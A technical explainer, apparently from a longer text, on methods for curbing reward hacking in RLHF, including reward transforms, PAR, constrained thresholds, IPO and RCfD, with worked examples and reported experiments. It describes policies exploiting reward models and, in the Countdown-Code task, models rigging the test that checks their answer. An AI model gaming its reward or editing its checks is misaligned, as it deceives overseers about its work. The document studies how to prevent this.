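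A ceiling of 2 is much less effective, because the exploit still scores a point more than the good answer, and with a weak enough KL penalty the policy will produce the exploit almost every time. The ceiling needs to be at about the score of a good answer, which is hard to know. The zero point of the scores can also differ between prompts, so a ceiling of 1 may be higher than any answer's score on one prompt and lower than every answer's score on another. On the second prompt, all the answers get the same reward and the policy learns nothing.

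### The log-sigmoid transform

One solution is to measure each score from the score of a reference response to the same prompt, $r_{\text{ref}}$. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, train on

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

They derive this formula by defining a good response as one that people would prefer to the reference response, which has probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ under the Bradley–Terry model. The goal is a policy that writes what the reference policy would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy weights each response by its probability of being good. Training with a KL penalty at $\beta = 1$ weights each response by $e^u$, so $u$ has to be the logarithm of that probability. Since the logarithm of a probability never exceeds zero, $u$ also meets the condition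 that the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty places on scores.

Suppose one response would beat the reference response 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it. At $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, compared with 1.01 for the log-sigmoid transform. The transform has an upper limit of zero but no lower limit, and it is almost linear far below the reference score, so improving a poor response still raises the reward by nearly as much as it would with raw scores.

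The reference score determines where the curve flattens. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set it at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt, which they estimated from 64 sampled responses. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO against a 220-million-parameter reward model, then judged it with a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL distance. At similar distances, it also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. The policy made less use of two known shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

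Neither step of the method improved results on its own. Subtracting the reference score made no difference, as expected from theory, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score did worse than using raw scores.

The transform also helps to combine several reward models. Suppose response A would beat the reference response 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while response B would beat it 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because B's high harmlessness score offsets its low helpfulness score. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B. If people judge the two qualities independently, these are the probabilities that each response beats the reference on both.

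### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples $M$ responses from the reference policy and averages the probability of beating each one:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}).$$

This reward always lies between 0 and 1. The method uses ten reference responses by default, but one worked about as well. With none, the method did much worse.

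| Lead over the reference response | PAR reward | Slope of the PAR reward | Raw-score $\beta$ equivalent to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 2 |

The first two points of lead add 0.38 to the reward, and the next four add only 0.12. Flattening the reward has the same effect as raising $\beta$, so the last column shows the flattening as an equivalent increase in $\beta$. With this experiment's $\beta$ of 0.005, a policy that is 6 points ahead has the same trade-off as one training on raw scores with a $\beta$ of 2. PAR therefore works like a KL penalty that grows stronger as the score rises.

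Unlike the log-sigmoid, PAR also flattens for very poor responses, so a small improvement to a response 6 points behind the reference barely raises its reward. This matters little if the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, since its average lead is then close to zero, where the curve is steepest.

The next table gives the highest share of the better answer, and so the highest true reward, that each reward can produce across all values of $\beta$ in the three-response example. The log-sigmoid's reference score is 1, the 85th percentile, and PAR's reference response is a single plain answer.

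| Reward | Plain, better, exploit | Highest share of the better answer | Exploit's share at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0, 1, 5 | 37% | 13% |
| Log-sigmoid | −1.31, −0.69, −0.02 | 61% | 19% |
| PAR | 0.50, 0.73, 0.99 | 60% | 19% |
| Ceiling of 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 63% | 18% |
| Ceiling of 1 | 0, 1, 1 | approaches 97% | approaches 3% |

If the exploit scored 50 instead of 5, the best result with raw scores would fall to 29%, no better than the reference policy. The other rows would hardly change, which is the main benefit of a bound, since nobody knows in advance how high an exploit will score.

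But the exploit still has the highest reward in every row except the last, where it ties. With PAR at $\beta = 0.02$, the best policy produces the exploit more than 99.9% of the time. An increasing function can shrink the exploit's lead but can't reverse the order. The rubric experiment described earlier produced reward hacking even though its reward never exceeded 1.

### How PAR performed

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. Their reward model was right on about 70% of test pairs. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained policy's answers with those of the supervised model that training started from.

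The first experiments varied only $\beta$ or a hard ceiling on the reward. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. Lowering the ceiling had a similar effect. Later experiments compared nine versions of training. Under plain PPO and several of the alternatives, including the log-sigmoid, the win rate began to fall once the proxy reward passed about 6. Under PAR, the proxy reward stayed below that level.

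The next table gives win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The supervised model scores 50% by definition.

| Method | After one pass over the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping around the running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Scaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
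| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of training, plain PPO had collapsed. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, its policy wrote of "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". PPO's best checkpoint, however, was about as good as PAR's. PAR's final checkpoint did slightly better than its nominal best, which the researchers had picked on a different test set, so gaps of a point or so mean little here. PAR keeps the policy near its peak for longer without raising the peak, so stopping at slightly the wrong time does much less harm. When training continued for a second pass, PAR held up while min–max scaling did not. Fu and colleagues still expect reward hacking if training goes on long enough.

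This version of clipping kept scores within one standard deviation of their running average, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. The result is therefore weak evidence against a fixed ceiling, which did help in the first experiment.

Part of PAR's advantage may come from a stronger effective KL penalty. At a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.005, PAR's penalty is at least four times as strong, relative to the score, as plain PPO's. Raising $\beta$ alone also reduced hacking, so a fairer test would tune $\beta$ separately for each method.

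Separate evidence suggests that the reward model becomes unreliable at high scores. For the methods that reshape the reward, its predicted probability that a response would beat the reference response matched the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 80%. Beyond that, the win rate dropped suddenly. In a single comparison, a probability of 80% means the response scored only 1.4 points higher than the reference. This supports flattening the reward early, at least for a reward model of this quality.

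Fu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the sigmoid. Suppose each answer earned 1 if a person preferred it to the reference response and 0 otherwise. Replacing this random verdict with its probability, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, keeps the average the same and makes the training signal less noisy. The proof compares the sigmoid only with other rewards that have the same average, so it doesn't show that the sigmoid is a better shape than a ceiling or a log-sigmoid. Their experiments provide more evidence about shape, since a curve that started flat and rose steeply only later made learning slower at first and then led to hacking.

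### Why GRPO behaved differently

With GRPO in place of PPO, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking, even with raw scores. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the proxy reward fell too. They suggest that PPO behaves differently because its value function has to predict the reward. Very large rewards are hard to predict, which makes the advantages erratic and the updates too aggressive. If so, part of PPO's collapse came from a training failure rather than from the policy exploiting the reward model, and bounding the reward helped by making it easier to predict.

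GRPO also weakens PAR's restraint on high scores. Suppose a group has two answers, with leads of 6 and 8. Their PAR rewards differ by only 0.002, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as with raw scores. A bounded reward therefore restrains GRPO mainly when it produces exact ties, as a hard ceiling can. In the experiment, PAR did only slightly better than plain GRPO late in training.

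### Stopping at a measured threshold

Instead of reshaping the score, training can aim for the average score at which the true reward peaks. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this level the *proxy point*. Their most successful method looks for the policy closest to the reference policy among those whose average scores equal the proxy points $\theta_i$:

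$$\min_\pi\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for each reward model } i.$$

To solve this, they give each reward model an adjustable weight $\mu_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and train the policy to maximise

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i] - \theta_i\big).$$

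While an average score is below its threshold, the algorithm raises the weight on that score. When the score rises above the threshold, the algorithm lowers the weight, if necessary below zero, so that training pushes the score back down.

With one reward model and a fixed positive weight, this is the usual KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/\mu$. Setting a threshold is thus a third way to choose among the same tilted policies, besides setting a KL penalty or a KL limit. In the three-response example, the true reward peaks when the average score is exactly 1, so a threshold of 1 gives the best $\beta$, about 1.75, without anyone having to guess it. The policy still gives the exploit 13% of the time.

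The method is more useful with several reward models, because it replaces hand-picked weights. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations with two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a person's reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity as the true reward. Pushing either reward too far lowered this average. The best pair of thresholds differed from the values at which the average peaked for each reward separately, since raising one reward also tends to change the other.

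The method beat PPO with fixed weights when both had the same number of preliminary tuning runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% gave worse results. A version that maximised both rewards, with the constraint that neither exceed its threshold, did worse, probably because the training was unstable.

All of this depends on measuring the true reward. The main method needed ten preliminary runs to find the thresholds. A variant that searched for them during a single run, occasionally checking the true reward, also performed well. But anyone who can make these checks can also use them to stop ordinary training early, so the main advantages of thresholds over early stopping are that they hold the policy in place and balance several rewards.

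Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, object that limits on the reward, like KL penalties, don't account for where the reward model is accurate. They divided a policy's responses by whether every token was plausible at that point, given the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when every token was plausible and on 58.1% when some weren't. A response can have a high score because it is unfamiliar or because it is good, and a threshold applies equally to both. Their method instead gives the lowest possible value to implausible tokens and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

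### Bounding the average or each response

PAR and ceilings limit the reward for each response, while a threshold limits only the average. This difference matters when a few responses have enormous scores. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy raised its average score by 20 points with a KL divergence of only 0.01 nats by giving extreme responses once in 1,000 attempts. That policy would meet a threshold set 20 points above the starting average. Because the constrained method minimises KL divergence, it would favour this policy over one that reached the threshold by improving its ordinary answers. With PAR, the same rare responses could add at most 0.001 to the average reward.

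Kwa and colleagues make the same point about applying a sigmoid to the average score, $\sigma(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r])$, and subtracting a KL penalty. Once the average is high, raising it further barely increases the objective, so the policy does best by minimising its KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, it can do this while keeping the average high, and its true reward ends up close to the reference policy's. Bounding each response's reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sigma(r)]$, prevents this. The two rewards in the GPT-2 experiment had narrow ranges, so the problem couldn't arise there.

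Safety methods often limit an average. Safe RLHF trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. A policy can satisfy that limit and still occasionally give a very harmful answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds that the theory behind adjustable multipliers guarantees the limit only for an average over the policies seen in training, and that nobody can compute this average for a large model. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty that applies whenever expected harm is above the limit.

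Bounding the reward for each response has a drawback if the true reward has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Clipping its profits and losses during training would penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one. Capping a chatbot's reward has the same effect on rare answers that do exceptional good or harm.

### Infinite margins in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores one could cap, but it has the same problem in another form. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, define the margin

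$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

It measures how much training has raised the odds of the preferred response, on a log scale. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, which is the reward model's loss with $\beta h$ in place of the difference in scores. If a share $p$ of people prefer $y_w$, the best margin is

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

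As $p$ approaches 1, this grows without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that when $p$ equals 1, the best policy never gives the rejected response, however large $\beta$ is, so the KL penalty no longer constrains the policy.

Datasets often contain unanimous preferences, even though people may rarely agree unanimously. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three independent comparisons will all favour it 51% of the time. Such data push a reward model's scores apart, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice reward models are regularised and never fit the data perfectly, which keeps the scores finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO loses this accidental protection because it skips the reward model.

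Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability itself. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) restates it, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that supplied the responses in the dataset. A probability can't exceed 1, so the first term can't overwhelm the second. PAR maximises nearly the same thing, with a reward model estimating the probability and the reference policy in the role of $\mu$.

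IPO doesn't need reinforcement learning, because its objective leads to a simple loss on recorded pairs:

$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, but IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of exactly $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. When people disagree about which response is better, the margin ends up below this value.

Suppose there are only two answers and the reference policy gives each half the time. The table shows how often the best policy gives the preferred one.

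| People who prefer it | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 10$ | IPO, $\beta = 1$ | IPO, $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| 99% | 99% | 61% | 62% | 51% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 51% |

Between 99% and 100%, the DPO policy at $\beta = 10$ jumps from a mild preference to certainty, while the IPO policies barely change. In general, the same $\beta$ restrains IPO more than DPO, so users of IPO need a smaller $\beta$ to get a policy that strongly prefers good answers.

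Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three possible answers and one comparison for each pair. DPO put all its probability on the winner at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as $\beta$ rose. In later summarisation experiments with language models by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same $\beta$ and seemed less prone to overoptimisation. Their 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO, but the 1-billion-parameter model still overoptimised almost at once. A finite margin controls how far the policy moves on the recorded pairs but does not directly control what happens to responses outside them.

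A fixed margin can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ nats, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 5 nats, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 148. If the reference policy was 1,000 times as likely to give the rejected response, the trained policy is almost 7 times as likely to give it. A small enough $\beta$ would correct this pair, but it would also move the policy further towards the worse response on every mislabelled pair.

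## Training towards the scores of preferred responses

IPO's loss rises once the margin on a recorded pair passes its target. A reward can have a target in the same way. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, take a demonstration, a response already known to be good, and reward the policy for scoring close to it. If $y_d$ is the demonstration for prompt $x$, the reward for a response $y$ is

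$$R_{\text{RCfD}}(x, y) = -\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y_d)\big)^2.$$

This method is called *Reward Calibration from Demonstration* (RCfD). It is a form of score matching, unrelated to the method of that name in diffusion models. A response earns the highest possible reward, 0, when its score equals the demonstration's. The demonstration can be a human-written answer or the preferred response in a comparison. RCfD uses only the demonstration's score, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to predict its words.

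### One prompt worked through

Suppose the demonstration for a prompt scores 4, and the policy writes four responses that score 3, 4, 5 and 8. Each advantage in the table is the response's reward minus the group's average.

| Score | Advantage when maximising the score | RCfD reward | Advantage under RCfD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −1 | +3.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +4.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | +3.5 |
| 8 | +3 | −16 | −11.5 |

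Ordinary training reinforces the response that scores 8 and discourages the one that matches the demonstration, while RCfD does the opposite. It penalises overshooting by one point as much as falling short by one point, and overshooting by four points sixteen times as much. If the policy later overshoots every time, with scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9, RCfD reinforces the responses that score 6 and 7, which brings the average back down.

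The ceilings in the previous section stop rewarding higher scores and the sigmoids nearly stop, but neither penalises a score for being too high. The thresholds that Moskovitz and colleagues measured do push scores back down, but they apply to the average over all prompts, and finding them requires some measure of the true reward. RCfD takes a separate target for each prompt from the data.

In the three-response example, a plain answer scores 0, a better answer 1 and an exploit 5. If the better answer is the demonstration, the three RCfD rewards are −1, 0 and −16. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives the better answer 75% of the time and almost never gives the exploit. With the raw scores and the same $\beta$, the best policy gives the exploit 98.7% of the time. Under RCfD, raising the exploit's score above 5 lowers its reward further, to −2,401 at a score of 50.

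The formula uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point cancels, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. The scale still matters, because doubling every score multiplies the RCfD reward by four.

### How far the best policy moves

A target also makes the choice of $\beta$ less critical. Suppose the reference policy's scores on a prompt are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the target is $t$. The best penalised policy multiplies this distribution by $e^{-(r - t)^2/\beta}$, which is a bell curve centred on the target. The product of two bell curves is another one, and its average is

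$$\frac{\beta\mu + 2\sigma^2 t}{\beta + 2\sigma^2}.$$

This always lies between the reference policy's average and the target. The table compares it with ordinary penalised training for $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and a target of 2, which the reference policy exceeds about 2% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Maximising: average score | Maximising: KL divergence | Target of 2: average score | Target of 2: KL divergence |
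|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 nats | 1.33 | 1.1 nats |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 nats | 1.90 | 2.9 nats |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1,250 nats | 1.98 | 3.8 nats |

A fiftyfold reduction in $\beta$ increases the KL divergence 2,500 times when the policy maximises the score, but only about threefold when it is trained towards a target score. At a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, the average of any other normally distributed quantity, including the true reward, can change by at most 2.7 of its own standard deviations. Most of the increase in KL divergence at small $\beta$ comes from the responses' scores clustering more tightly around the target, because a squared distance also penalises spread.

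Heavy tails are also less dangerous. In the earlier example, a policy added 20 points to its average score by giving responses that score above 10,000 once in 1,000 attempts. Under RCfD, with a target of 2, those responses would lower the average reward by at least 100,000.

### Sequence likelihood

Rita and colleagues tested RCfD on three tasks. In each, they trained a policy of about 7 billion parameters with PPO and used no KL penalty with RCfD. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model judged the results by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person wrote the text. They think this judge is mainly useful for detecting extreme failures.

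In the first task, the policy continued Wikipedia articles. The score was the average log-probability per token that a frozen language model assigned to the continuation, and the demonstration was the article's real continuation.

| Text | Average log-probability per token | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles | −1.95 | 73% |
| Starting model | −2.28 | 20% |
| Starting model, temperature 0.96 | −1.96 | 33% |
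| RL maximising the score | −0.19 | 1% |
| RCfD | −1.94 | 33% |

A log-probability of −1.95 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% per token, and −0.19 corresponds to 83%. Repetitive text is that predictable, unlike ordinary text. When asked to continue an article about the Alexander Briggs House, the score-maximising policy wrote that the house's design "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House", then repeated the opening of the article several times.

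RCfD avoided this. The average log-probability of its text also stayed steady in texts much longer than those it was trained on, whereas that of the supervised model's text fell with length. But lowering the starting model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.96, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely and needs no training, did just as well on both measures in the table.

### Film reviews

In the second task, the policy received the first ten tokens of a positive film review and had to finish it. A small classifier scored how positive the text was, and the rest of the real review served as the demonstration.

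| Method | Average score | Judged positive | Judged human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Starting model | 1.10 | 73% | 68% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| RL, $\beta = 0$ | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| RL, $\beta = 0.1$ | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
| RL, $\beta = 0.3$ | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to string together praise such as "beautifully crafted" and "superbly acted" until the text lost its meaning. With a penalty, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gave the best results according to the judge, while 0.3 came closest to the scores of the real reviews. Rita and colleagues note that nobody could have predicted these values without running the sweep. RCfD needed no sweep over $\beta$ and matched the real reviews' scores as closely as $\beta = 0.3$ did.

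The policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ did better than the RCfD policy, however. The judge classified six percentage points more of its reviews as human-written, and slightly more of them were positive. Its average score was half a point above that of the real reviews, so RCfD would have trained it to score lower. The judge is too crude for this difference to be strong evidence that the target was too low, but the result doesn't support the idea that matching the scores gives the best text.

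### Summaries

In the third task, which is closest to ordinary RLHF, the policy summarised Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human comparisons scored the summaries. For each of 22,000 posts, annotators had compared two summaries and were confident about which was better, and the preferred summary served as the demonstration.

| Method | Average score | Tokens | Judged good | Judged natural | Judged verbose |
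|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred summaries | 4.14 | 40 | 94% | 80% | 41% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 | 76% | 50% | 74% |
| RL, $\beta = 0$ | 5.64 | 95 | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| RL, $\beta = 0.12$ | 3.92 | 136 | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 97% | 87% |

RCfD reached its target almost exactly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same summaries matched their length but scored 4 points lower, so imitating the wording of good summaries did not reproduce their scores.

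RCfD compares less favourably with unpenalised RL. The unpenalised policy scored 1.5 points above the preferred summaries, yet the judge rated it at least as highly as RCfD on every measure, and its summaries were shorter. RCfD therefore had no overoptimisation to prevent, which Rita and colleagues suggest is because the reward model was good enough to withstand the optimisation. So on the task most like RLHF, the experiment shows that RCfD can reach a target score but not that reaching it is useful.

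### The case for a target

The argument for aiming at demonstrations' scores depends on three premises:

1. The reward model is reliable at the scores that demonstrations receive.
2. A response that scores the same as a demonstration is about as good.
3. The demonstrations are good enough to be the goal.

If all three hold, a policy that reaches the target is as good as the demonstrations, and training can stop there without loss. Any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

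### Whether the reward model is reliable at those scores

Demonstrations usually resemble the reward model's training data, and preferred responses are often part of it. Very high scores tend to come from text that nobody has compared. Fu and colleagues conclude that very large rewards can stop reflecting the quality of a response. If nearly every response in the data scored below 6, a score of 4 deserves more trust than a score of 40.

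But the reward model's reliability depends on the text as well as the score. Dai and colleagues found that a reward model is much less accurate on responses with tokens that are implausible given its training data, and that such responses became more common as training went on. A strange response can score 4 just as a normal one can, and RCfD rewards both equally. A target score removes the reward for extreme scores, which makes the policy less likely to produce strange responses but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

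Using the reward model's own training data to set the target can also distort it. The reward model in the summary experiment was trained on several preference datasets, including the one that supplied the demonstrations. Training raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, so a preferred summary may score higher than a new summary of the same quality. If so, the target is slightly too high. Scoring preferred summaries that the reward model hasn't seen would help measure this effect.

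### Whether equal scores mean equal quality

Write each score as the true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + e$. If a response matches the score of its demonstration, then

$$r^*(y) - r^*(y_d) = e(y_d) - e(y).$$

A response that matches the score of a preferred response is equally good only if the reward model makes the same error on both. A poor response can reach the target if the reward model scores it too highly.

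This happens even if the errors are pure noise. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1, averaging 3 for demonstrations and 0 for the reference policy's responses, and that every score includes an independent error with a variance of 1. By the regressional Goodhart identity, a demonstration that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 3. A response from the reference policy that scores 3 has an expected true reward of only 1.5, because that score is unusually high for the policy and, on average, half of the excess is error. A policy that learns to give such responses matches the average score of the demonstrations but closes only half of the gap in true reward.

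In this example, the policy would have to score 6 to be as good as the demonstrations, but RCfD would penalise it for doing so. A target helps when higher scores come from worse text, as in extremal Goodhart, but holds the policy back when errors are only noise. If we don't know which kind of error dominates, we can't tell whether the demonstrations' score is too high or too low a target.

The experiments include two clear cases where the scores were equal but the results differed. In one, RCfD matched the score of human-written Wikipedia articles, but the judge took 33% of its texts for human writing, compared with 73% of the real articles. The score only measures predictability, so it can't be used to detect invented facts. One RCfD text placed the English witch-hunter Matthew Hopkins at the Salem witch trials, which began 45 years after his death.

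In the other case, summarisation, RCfD's summaries averaged 138 tokens and the preferred ones 40, though their scores were nearly identical. The reward model evidently gave long and short summaries about the same score, so training to match scores did not favour the short ones.

Rita and colleagues fixed this by adding a second score, the number of tokens. They computed the squared distance from the demonstration for each score, put the two on a common scale and added them. The average length fell to 39 tokens, the average score was 4.23, and the judge called 40% of the summaries verbose, almost the same share as for the preferred ones. Ordinary RL can also combine a score with a length penalty, but someone has to tune the penalty's weight. The best weight in their sweep gave summaries of 50 tokens with an average score of 4.68.

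RCfD's most convincing result is that it matches several scores without tuning their weights, but this works only for differences that someone has noticed and can measure. The length-corrected summaries often began with "The writer" or "The narrator", while the supervised model, which had learned the demonstrations' wording, wrote in the first person. Neither score depended on this difference, so training did not correct it.

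### An exploit with an ordinary score

RCfD discourages exploits only when they score too high. In the three-response example, suppose the exploit scores 1, the same as the better answer and the demonstration. Both then get the maximum reward of 0. With a KL penalty, the policy keeps them in the reference policy's ratio of 29 to 1. Without one, a policy that always gives the exploit does as well on the objective as one that always gives the better answer.

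Such exploits may be common, because a policy can often control how much it uses them. If padding adds a point to a summary's score, the policy can write a summary that scores 3 and pad it to 4. RCfD removes the incentive to pad it past 4. But if padding is easier to learn than writing a better summary, RCfD doesn't stop the policy from reaching 4 by padding.

An extreme case is a test with only two outcomes, pass or fail. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) uses a task called Countdown-Code, in which a model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns a file with its solution and a copy of the test that checks it. It is supposed to leave the test unchanged, but it can easily pass by editing it. A correct solution, a rigged test and a successful demonstration all score 1. Since $-(r - 1)^2$ equals $r - 1$ when $r$ is 0 or 1, RCfD would be the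 same as ordinary RL on every prompt whose demonstration passes.

Ordinary RL failed badly on this task, with hacking rates above 96%. Damani and colleagues solved the problem by comparing the responses themselves with demonstrations instead of comparing their scores. Their method, VARL, trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the policy's output from demonstrations. The reward is

$$R_{\text{VARL}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{passes}] \times D,$$

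where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. A response therefore has to pass the test and look like a demonstration. The discriminator keeps training as the policy changes. Hacking began to spread around step 30, then fell to almost zero, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise it. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with a hacking rate of 1%, even though 10% of the demonstrations were themselves rigged.

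### Whether the demonstrations are good enough

A preferred response is better than the one it was compared with, which may have been poor. Rita and colleagues kept only pairs on which annotators were confident, but one summary can be clearly better than another without being good.

A weak demonstration can train the policy away from better answers. In the three-response example, if the plain answer is the demonstration, the RCfD rewards are 0 for the plain answer, −1 for the better answer and −25 for the exploit. At $\beta = 0.5$, training removes the exploit but also reduces the better answer's share from 29% under the reference policy to 5%. Similarly, on a pass-or-fail task, RCfD rewards the policy for failing when the demonstration fails.

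The policy may also be able to outperform every demonstration. If a program's score is its speed and the demonstration takes two seconds, RCfD penalises a correct program that takes one second. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, strong models now exceed what most people could demonstrate, so a human-level target would make little sense.

Matching demonstrations may not even bring the policy up to their level. Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs in programs, using 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations. When the reward depended only on whether the discriminator classified a fix as human, the policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but its accuracy didn't improve. When the reward also required the fix to pass its tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. The discriminator could detect the size of an edit much more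 easily than its correctness. RCfD on a score that doesn't track correctness would presumably have the same weakness.

For open-ended tasks, the demonstrators' level is a more reasonable goal. Unpenalised RL gained an extra 1.5 points in the summary experiment, but this made no visible difference to the judge's ratings, and the judge already called 99% of RCfD's summaries good. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports something similar for harmlessness. On a reward model whose scores ran from −36 to 0, over 90% of the responses that scored at least −12 were harmless. The paper concludes that reaching a threshold like this is enough, and applies the threshold when the model generates text rather than during training. But one harmful response in ten would still be too many for some uses, and the share of harmless responses kept rising with the score.

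A threshold of this kind is one-sided, since a response loses nothing by exceeding it. RCfD could also be made one-sided by penalising only responses that score below the demonstration, which would cap the reward at the demonstration's score. The policy could then surpass its demonstrations, but it would have no incentive to return to their scores after overshooting. In the three-response example, with the better answer as the demonstration, the exploit would again receive the same reward as that answer.

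*Echo-N1* (2025) gives some evidence that a soft limit isn't enough. It took preferred answers from a preference dataset as fixed references and rewarded the policy with the predicted probability of beating them. This delayed reward hacking, which began after about 4,000 samples instead of about 3,000 with the raw score. But a higher score still earned a higher reward, however far it was above the preferred answer's score. Rita and colleagues didn't compare RCfD with a one-sided version, so it remains unknown how much the penalty on overshooting contributes.

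### Where the targets come from

Unlike ordinary RLHF, RCfD needs a demonstration for every training prompt. So it couldn't have used the unlabelled prompts from InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage as they were, but it could have used the prompts from the comparison stage, each of which came with a highest-ranked answer. Rita and colleagues also suggest selecting good responses from existing text, asking annotators to mark excellent ones, or generating them with a stronger model.

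For prompts without demonstrations, they proposed training a regressor to predict from the prompt alone what a demonstration would score, but left this for future work. The idea is plausible because the policy isn't given the demonstration either, so it already has to learn roughly what the regressor would predict. If good responses score 3 on some prompts and 5 on similar ones, and nothing in the prompts shows which to expect, the policy does best by aiming for 4.

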